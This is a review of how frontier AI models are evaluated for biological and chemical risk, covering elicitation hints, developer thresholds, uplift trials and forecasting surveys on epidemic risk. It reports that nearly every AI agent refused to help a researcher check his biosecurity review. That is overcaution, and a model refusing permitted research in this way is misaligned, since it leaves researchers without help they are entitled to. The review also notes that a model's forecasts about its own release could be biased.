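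Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent, which could mean that the agents share blind spots or that some criteria are unreasonable. Reilly and colleagues tested this on five decisions that every agent had got wrong. They added one sentence that pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, and it got all five right. Its overall score rose from 20% to 75% on one task, but only from 35% to 40% on another.

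In the task with the largest gain, four of the five agents had thought of the right experiment but ranked it second. The added sentence was an instruction to GPT-6 Astra to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a correlate. Reilly and colleagues argue that hints like this add no biological knowledge, so the model must already have had it.

The results support that conclusion about knowledge, but whoever wrote the hints knew the answers, and working out which evidence matters is much of what the benchmark is meant to measure. Each hint also had only one run, so chance could account for some of the change. The experiment does suggest that a model's usefulness depends heavily on who is using it. An experienced scientist might supply, without thinking, a sentence that a novice wouldn't know was missing.

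The result also shows why elicitation matters in evaluations. GPT-6 Astra's original score was a fair estimate of its performance without guidance, but it underestimated what the model could do with slightly better instructions. A later model might not need a hint, or users might find a general instruction that works on many tasks.

OpenAI has tried another approach, asking models to forecast experiments in an internal test called Bio-Probe. According to OpenAI's description, quoted by Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the test uses 21 experimental results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026 and had not shared publicly. For each one, the model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

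The results are unpublished, so a model can't recall them. The format also suits choosing experiments, since a researcher who could predict results well would waste less time on ideas that fail. The answers are probabilities, so OpenAI can score the model as it would a human forecaster and check whether outcomes the model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

OpenAI calls the test exploratory, and 21 results are too few for much precision. If each hypothesis had a 50% chance of being supported, a model would have to predict at least 15 correctly before luck became an unlikely explanation, since guessing would do that well about 4% of the time. Academics may also mostly test hypotheses they expect to be right, in which case a model could do well by always predicting success. A fair test would compare the model with that rule, and ideally with scientists who had read the same background.

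Turner also quotes OpenAI on a simulated laboratory, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan several weeks of work with harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. This could eventually show whether a model needs its user's judgement. But a simulation contains only the problems its designers thought to include, and OpenAI has not yet decided what score would be concerning.

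### Where the thresholds stand

While these questions remain open, OpenAI has continued the precautionary policy it adopted in 2025. That year it treated ChatGPT agent, its most capable agent, as High in biological and chemical risk, the first time it had used that classification. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that the company was treating all three models in its new family as High, including Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

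Anthropic now uses two thresholds. The lower one, CB-1, concerns help with existing chemical and biological weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, concerns help with new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 said the company was treating the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model's results differed only modestly from those of the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1, and it had not overcome several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2.

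When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who intended harm.

Anthropic then changed the threshold, according to its August *Risk Report* (2026). A company may have good reasons to revise a definition once it has learned more about the risk, but a prediction from early 2026 about when a model would cross CB-2 may no longer have a clear resolution. OpenAI's new definition of High created the same difficulty for forecasters in 2025.

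In November Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical or cybersecurity work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic judged that this model had not crossed CB-2 either.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the decision. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the main results from a trial in which each team of experts spent 16 hours on one of two scenarios. No report for any model so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model.

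These results are compatible because a model can save a lot of time on a plan that still wouldn't work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new or which technical details mattered. The experts and LabBench had found similar weaknesses in other models. In OpenAI's system card, which Turner quotes, two specialists in pandemic science also found GPT-6.2 Astra weak at combining known ideas into new ones.

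Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point, when someone overcomes these weaknesses, and wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." He also asked Anthropic to state clearly what result would have crossed the threshold.

A calculation about critical failures gives his worry some support. Suppose a fatal error could occur at 18 places in a plan, independently and with the same probability at each.

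| Average critical failures per plan | Chance that a plan has none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 4.3 | 0.7% |
| 1.8 | 15% |
| 0.9 | 40% |

A fall from 6.6 to 4.3 is a substantial improvement, yet almost every plan would still fail. After a similar further fall, the number of plans with no fatal error would rise suddenly. Evaluators who recorded only whether a plan was viable would see no improvement for several generations of models and then a jump. These percentages are only illustrations, because real errors are not independent and even a protocol with no errors on paper can be hard to carry out.

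The same arithmetic suggests part of an answer to Mowshowitz. The average number of critical failures falls steadily while the success rate is still close to zero, so it can serve as a warning before any plan works. For this, evaluators would have to repeat the same trial on successive models, under equal conditions and with larger groups than Anthropic's. They would also have to publish the cutoff that would change their decision. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview, setting the cutoff for its first trial at an average of 1.8 critical failures. For the higher threshold, one criterion was that at least a third of the specialists, and no fewer than three, give the model's help the top rating, but none did.

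Steady measurements help less if the change comes from a new way of using an existing model. The hints in LabBench show how quickly a score can rise without new training. Evaluators can look for such gains by giving a model expert hints, better tools and more attempts, and reporting those scores beside the ordinary ones. If the difference is large, a small discovery by users could make the model much more capable, which is a reason to base safeguards on the higher score. Evaluators can also retest released models when new methods appear. They can't rule out a method that nobody has thought of yet, so a developer that relies on their results needs to leave some margin for it.

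## 2025 and 2026: turning test results into forecasts of dual-use ability

Most people who follow biology scores want to know what they mean for public safety. Answering that requires three forecasts: when models will reach a given score, how much practical ability this will give to which people, and how much that ability will raise the risk of harm. Public discussion often conflates the three, so people mistake a surprise about timing for a surprise about risk. Forecasters have now made all three kinds of forecast, and their answers are hard to reconcile.

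### Dates, ability and risk

Most forecasters expected models to match the best team of virologists only after 2030, but o3 did so by April 2025. Forecasters then expected 27% of novices with models to complete the laboratory trial's core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Anyone who had raised all their expectations of AI after the virology result would have overestimated the trial result even more. Knowing in advance when a model would reach a given score would have helped little in forecasting the trial, because the outcome also depended on what novices did with the models' advice.

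A forecast of ability must also specify who will be using the model. With the same generation of models, novices working at a screen became about 3.4 times as accurate, while novices in a laboratory completed the core tasks no more often than people without a model. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the on-screen trial, wrote that expertise that used to be a natural barrier "can be externalized to a general-purpose model". Their participants answered questions and did computing tasks, so the claim is well supported only for expertise that people can use at a screen.

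Besides ability, risk depends on factors such as how many people want to cause harm, whether anyone stops them and what safeguards are in place. A model could make many people more capable and barely change the risk if none of them wanted to hurt anyone. It could also raise the risk considerably by helping the very few who did, and a trial with ordinary volunteers would be unlikely to reveal this.

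Forecasts of risk are also almost impossible to score. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophic epidemic in a given year at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. If no such epidemic occurs, their surprise is 0.004 bits and 0.02 bits respectively, and nobody could tell from this whose forecast was better. Even if the true risk were 1.5% every year, there would be a 5% chance of going about 200 years without such an epidemic. Researchers can still check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other and change sensibly with new evidence.

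### Two surveys about epidemics

The survey behind the virology forecasts, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, also asked experts and superforecasters to estimate the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. Respondents then estimated the risk if AI had each of 13 hypothetical capabilities. If a model matched the top virology team, the median expert thought the risk would be 1.5%, five times as high. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts, and the Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave similar answers.

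The experts thought safeguards could offset most of such an increase. Their median estimate was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to produce a particular virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required companies that make synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. These measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. This scenario involves a different capability from the virology score, so the same reduction may not apply to the 1.5%. The experts also evaluated the measures together, so the 0.4% doesn't show what the AI companies could achieve alone.

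The second survey accompanied the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues asked the 77 people who had forecast the trial's results for the probability of an outbreak in 2028 that caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The question covered accidental releases as well as deliberate ones. The median forecast was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

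Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing that the models had helped less than expected. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The reported median fell by a third, to 0.2%, but both medians are rounded to one digit, so the true change could be considerably smaller or larger.

Forecasters saw each other's estimates before answering again, so we can't attribute the whole change to the trial. Someone who had said 0.005% might well have moved towards the group, which could explain why an estimate of risk would rise even after the trial showed that models were less helpful than expected. Seeing each other's estimates also makes the panel's greater agreement in the second round weaker evidence of accuracy, since people can converge on a wrong number.

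Parry and colleagues also asked what forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial in 2026 produced various results.

| Assumed share of novices completing the core tasks | Median estimate of outbreak risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% with models, 5% without | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The estimates lie close to a straight line, with risk rising by about 0.2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the success rate. Extended to zero success, the line gives a risk of about 0.2%. So the forecasters seem to have attributed most of the 0.3% to causes the trial didn't measure, which could include accidents in established laboratories and the actions of people who already have the skills. This would explain why a tenfold increase in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, raised the median only about fourfold.

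### A consistency check

The first survey's two figures limit what its respondents can have believed about the virology score. Call a forecaster's overall estimate of the risk *R*. Call it *R*₁ on the assumption that a model matches the top team, and *R*₀ on the assumption that no model does. If *q* is the probability that a model does, then

*R* = *qR*₁ + (1 − *q*)*R*₀.

With *R* = 0.3% and *R*₁ = 1.5%, *q* is at most 20%, and it reaches 20% only for someone who thinks there would be no risk without the score. The table gives *q* for other values of *R*₀.

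| Risk if no model reaches the score (*R*₀) | Implied chance that one does (*q*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 0.1% | 14% |
| 0.2% | 8% |
| 0.25% | 4% |

The condition in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* was that a model would achieve the result in the first quarter of 2026. Most respondents didn't expect this until after 2030, so a low *q* is consistent with their other answers.

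Once o3 had matched the top team, *q* was 1 and the equation became *R* = *R*₁. Based on their earlier answers, a forecaster should then have raised their estimate of the risk to 1.5%, unless they had decided that the score was a weaker signal of danger than they had thought. Yet the median in the second survey, which began at least four months after o3's result became public, was still 0.3%.

The disappointing laboratory trial can't explain this, because forecasters gave the 0.3% before they knew its result. At that point they expected models to more than double novices' success.

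The two surveys asked different people different questions. The second question was broader in one way, since economic damage alone could satisfy it, which should have made its estimates slightly higher. The mix of respondents doesn't easily explain the second survey's lower estimates, because superforecasters and experts gave similar answers in the first. Chance in sampling is also unlikely to explain the whole gap, since at least half the experts in the first survey gave a conditional risk of 1.5% or more, while about three-quarters of the second panel gave 1% or less.

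Medians can also break the equation when every individual obeys it. Here are three invented forecasters whose estimates are all consistent.

| | Chance of the score (*q*) | Risk with it (*R*₁) | Risk without it (*R*₀) | Overall risk (*R*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Ben | 10% | 1.5% | 0.05% | about 0.2% |
| Carla | 50% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

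The median overall risk is 0.3% and the median conditional risk is 1.5%, as in the real survey, but the median *q* is 50%. The 20% limit therefore applies to a person who holds both median views, and the panel's median *q* could have been higher. This doesn't explain what happened after o3, however. When *q* is 1 for everybody, each person's overall risk *R* should equal their conditional risk *R*₁, so the two medians should also be equal.

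Safeguards may explain part of the difference. Anthropic and OpenAI had each applied stronger biological safeguards by July 2025, and the second panel may have considered them. But the first panel's estimate of 0.4% with safeguards also assumed a legal requirement to screen orders, which AI companies can't impose. Some members of the second panel may also not have known about o3's score.

Respondents could also reasonably have decided that the score meant less than they had thought. A respondent who thought the score was years away may have assumed that AI would improve in many other ways before a model reached it. Suppose they put the risk at 2.3% if models gave beginners substantial practical help and at 0.3% if they didn't, and thought a model with that score would have a 60% chance of giving such help. Their conditional forecast would be 0.6 × 2.3% + 0.4 × 0.3% = 1.5%. Then a model reaches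 the score much earlier than expected, and beginners don't seem noticeably more capable. If the respondent lowers the 60% to 5%, their forecast falls to 0.4%.

Reinterpreting a warning sign after it appears is a legitimate way to learn from evidence, but a forecaster who does this every time will never have to change their mind. To guard against this, researchers could ask respondents beforehand what else they would expect to see if the score did signal danger.

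The second survey provides some evidence that people exaggerate when they answer hypothetical questions. Before the trial's results came out, the median forecaster expected 27% of novices with models to succeed and put the outbreak risk at 0.3%. Yet when asked to assume a success rate of 25%, the panel gave a median risk of 0.7%. The panel's hypothetical answers implied that a drop in expected success from 27% to 5% would lower its risk estimate by about 0.4 percentage points, but the estimate actually fell by about 0.1 points.

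This also has innocent explanations. The hypothetical question concerned 2026 models and assumed that only 5% of people would succeed without a model, while the forecasters had originally expected 12%. If they were thinking about how much models added, fivefold uplift would have worried them more than the 2.3-fold uplift they expected. But the risk should depend more on the number of people able to do the work than on the ratio, and that number is almost the same in both cases. Asking people to imagine a striking result probably also makes them look for reasons why it would matter.

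We can't tell from the surveys how much each explanation contributes. The simplest way to find out would be to tell the 68 people in the first survey about o3 and ask them to estimate the risk again. If they answered 1.5%, the gap between the surveys would come mainly from who was surveyed and how the questions were worded. If they answered 0.3%, researchers could ask what had changed their minds.

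### When a benchmark stops being informative

Scores can also become less informative for statistical reasons. The RAND study *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty together with each test-taker's ability. In a common version of this theory, the information a question gives about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of answering correctly. A question with *p* = 0.95 gives only about a fifth as much information as one with *p* = 0.5.

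Ellison and colleagues found that many biology benchmark tasks were no longer informative, but some harder tasks still distinguished between models. Recent improvements were mostly on difficult tasks thought relevant to real-world risk. A benchmark's average can hide these improvements because the easy questions dilute them.

A forecasting question about an average score can therefore become useless before it resolves. A question about the hardest tasks would stay useful longer, but someone would need to show that success on those tasks affects what people can do. Ellison and colleagues describe the tasks' relevance to risk as theoretical.

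### From trial results to a range of risk

A panel's overall estimate doesn't show which assumptions produced it. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for GovAI, addressed this by dividing the risk into parts. Luca Righetti, who was later one of the laboratory trial's senior authors, considered only individuals or very small groups who try to cause an epidemic. His estimate combines six broad factors:

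- how many people there are at different levels of training
- what share of them could do the technical work
- what share someone would catch or stop
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attempt would be to start an epidemic
- how many people would die if it did

He based the values on historical cases, comparisons with other rare events, a forecasting survey and interviews with specialists. He then repeatedly drew random values from the plausible range for each factor to see how uncertain the final estimate was.

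The report ties a change in risk to two results that evaluators could measure. In the first, AI raises the share of science graduates who succeed at demanding virology work by 10 percentage points in a randomised trial. In the second, experts in a study judge AI-assisted plans satisfactory, a standard that no plan met in RAND's 2023 exercise. Righetti estimated that if models met both conditions and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

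| | Before | After models meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Median of 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value with 90% probability. Righetti's central estimates imply about 12,000 additional deaths a year on average, although in most years there would be none. He puts the cost at around $100 billion a year and notes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

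The uncertainty about each estimate is much larger than the difference between them. Righetti's upper limit for the present risk is about 70 times his lower limit, while the change in AI raises his central estimate about sevenfold. The increase itself may be less uncertain than either estimate, even though their ranges overlap. If he has overestimated the chance that an attempt would start an epidemic, for example, both estimates are too high but the ratio between them stays the same.

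Some of the increase comes from Righetti's assumption that people in some groups would be more likely to try if AI made success more likely. No capability evaluation can check this assumption, so two readers could accept the same trial result and still disagree considerably about the danger. They could see where they disagree, though, which they could not do if each had given only a final number.

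The 11 reviewers, six subject experts and five superforecasters, gave estimates broadly similar to Righetti's. This only modestly supports his figures, because they were reviewing his report and his numbers may have influenced theirs. Righetti also notes that experts on nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions using similar models. He presents the report as a way to organise judgement and does not use it to recommend particular decisions.

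The laboratory trial shows roughly how the models of mid-2025 compared with Righetti's threshold. The upper end of its 95% interval for the effect on completing all the core tasks was 6.9 percentage points in the models' favour, below his 10-point mark. The trial used easier tasks than his threshold describes, so a gain of 10 points on the harder work seems even less likely. However, the trial lasted only eight weeks, and not all its participants were science graduates.

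His estimates also imply that risk rises much more steeply with ability than the trial's forecasters thought. For every 10-point rise in novices' success, the forecasters' answers imply about 0.2 percentage points of added risk, his imply about 0.85, and his reviewers' imply about 0.5. Part of the gap is reasonable, because his scenario involves harder laboratory work and includes help with planning. Even so, the two methods would give quite different answers to anyone using a trial result to set policy.

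*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews what biosecurity evaluations across the field measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. Stephen Turner is a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years. When he announced the review in September 2026, he said he had tried to check an early draft with a team of AI agents that had access to all his sources. Nearly every model eventually refused because of the subject, so he finished the checking by hand.

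One researcher's experience shows that safeguards can hinder the people who study the risk, but it doesn't measure how well those safeguards work against someone determined to get around them.

### Which forecasters were wrong, and in which direction

Domain experts forecast more accurately than superforecasters on the 2022 questions about AI benchmarks. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and virologists least accurately. Neither experts nor superforecasters predicted the results of the virology test well.

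The superforecasters gave lower figures than the experts in both cases. They expected lower benchmark scores in 2022, when the results were high, and fewer successful novices in 2025, when the results were low. A group that always expected less change than other people would have produced the same record without being any better at one kind of question, so these two cases don't show that experts should forecast benchmarks and superforecasters should forecast trials.

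The experts who did well on the 2022 questions worked on AI, while those who forecast the trial worked on biosecurity or virology. Nobody in either comparison was an expert on novices.

Ranking the forecasters gives somewhat stronger evidence than the medians alone that the virologists did worse on the trial. Parry and colleagues ranked all 77 forecasters by their accuracy on 12 questions with known answers. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance that none of the 17 virologists would make the top 15 is about 1.5%. Parry and colleagues acknowledge that the top-fifth cutoff was arbitrary and that they tried others. The 12 questions also came from one study, so the ranking mostly measures who correctly anticipated that trial's results.

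Forecasters' accuracy on the trial also did little to predict their views about risk. The 15 most accurate forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but opinions within each group varied far more than this. After the result, they lowered their median to 0.10%. A policymaker who trusted only these forecasters would get a slightly lower estimate, but would have no evidence that skill at predicting a laboratory trial carries over to predicting epidemics.

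### Forecasts for the next trial

The second survey also produced forecasts that Active Site could soon test by repeating the trial. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with models to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat with newer models, and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

If the model group again had 77 people, 7% would be about five completions, only one more than in 2025. The middle half of forecasters gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. Only a result of exactly five completions would fall in that range, and even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, the chance of that result would be less than one in five. Anything from two to ten completions, or about 3% to 13%, would be compatible with the forecast.

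A trial of the same size therefore could not easily distinguish the 2026 forecast of 7% from the 2030 forecast of 11%. Even if the true rate had already reached 11%, the trial would produce ten or fewer completions about three times in four. But 12 or more completions, at least 16% of the group, would be strong evidence that the 7% forecast was too low.

The forecast now looks somewhat too low, because forecasters made it before they could know why the novices had failed. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues showed that many of the novices had followed faulty advice of a kind newer models no longer give, and suggested that future trials could find greater uplift. But better advice on one task may not greatly increase the number of novices who finish all three.

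Active Site had committed to repeating the trial, and it has a new study of novices under way or recently finished. In November 2026, MATS's *Active Site*, a description of research projects for a fellowship programme, said the organisation expected to have a "rich dataset" from this 2026 study by the time the fellows started. Active Site had not published a result by that month, so the 7% forecast remains untested. The new study may not resolve the forecast if it uses different tasks or allows a different amount of time, because Parry and colleagues asked about a repeat with the same design, tasks and sample size.

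### Keeping a better record

Recording forecasts before anyone knows the result is the most basic of several changes that would make the next surprise easier to interpret. In his post for METR, Righetti calls preregistered predictions a very useful reference point for the laboratory trial. For a conditional question, a good record would include all four quantities in the equation above, so researchers could check the answers for consistency.

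Forecasters also need current scores, and few of those who predicted that the virology result would come in the 2030s can have had them. An institute that surveys the same people repeatedly can give them new scores each time and repeat a conditional question after its condition has been met. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth round of such a panel, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public made forecasts about AI catastrophes, smaller incidents and cybercrime. Nobody has published a comparable series that tracks one panel's estimates of biological risk as new models are released.

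Testing before release gives developers time to act on a result, but laboratory trials take too long to run before each release. Righetti therefore wants large trials about twice a year, alongside quick tests of every model. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. He also suggests a continuous trial, with new participants joining as new models appear, if governments ever need constant evidence.

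This schedule leaves a gap of some months when a model could be more dangerous than anyone has measured. Righetti considers the gap tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can tighten safeguards later. He accepts that his argument fails for irreversible releases, such as a model with weights that anyone can download. For those, the quick tests would have to be good enough by themselves, or the developer would have to wait for a trial.

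Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that started after a worrying trial would be too late. Righetti recommends that developers beforehand build and test them and consider what results should trigger their use. Using safeguards early also gives a developer time to reduce how many harmless questions they block.

Repeated trials would help show whether the cheaper tests are reliable. Active Site's projects for the fellowship include estimating how its participants would have done with a different model, and building a computer simulation of laboratory work based on what participants did. A new model could go through the simulation quickly. To test the simulation, Active Site would have to use it to predict the results of a trial and then run the trial. If the predictions were good, developers would have something much closer to a laboratory result before each release. But a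 simulation based on people who used 2025 models may not capture the mistakes people make with better ones.

AI systems may soon make many of the forecasts themselves. ForecastBench compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and questions about economic and other data series. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which often concern one-off events.

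The evidence that these AI systems match superforecasters has limits. The institute last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new forecasts in autumn 2026. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi AI's system but between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind, which makes it harder to rule out that superforecasters are ahead of the latter systems.

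AI systems could forecast the score of every new model on every private benchmark, and revise the forecasts whenever a result came out. Human panels are too slow and expensive for this. Within a year or two there could be hundreds of scored forecasts about dual-use ability, instead of the handful that now exist. Forecasts of catastrophic risk would benefit less, since an AI system's estimate of 0.3% is as hard to check as a person's. Developers would also need to keep a model's forecasts separate from decisions about its own release, because they might have trained it, deliberately or not, in ways that bias those forecasts.
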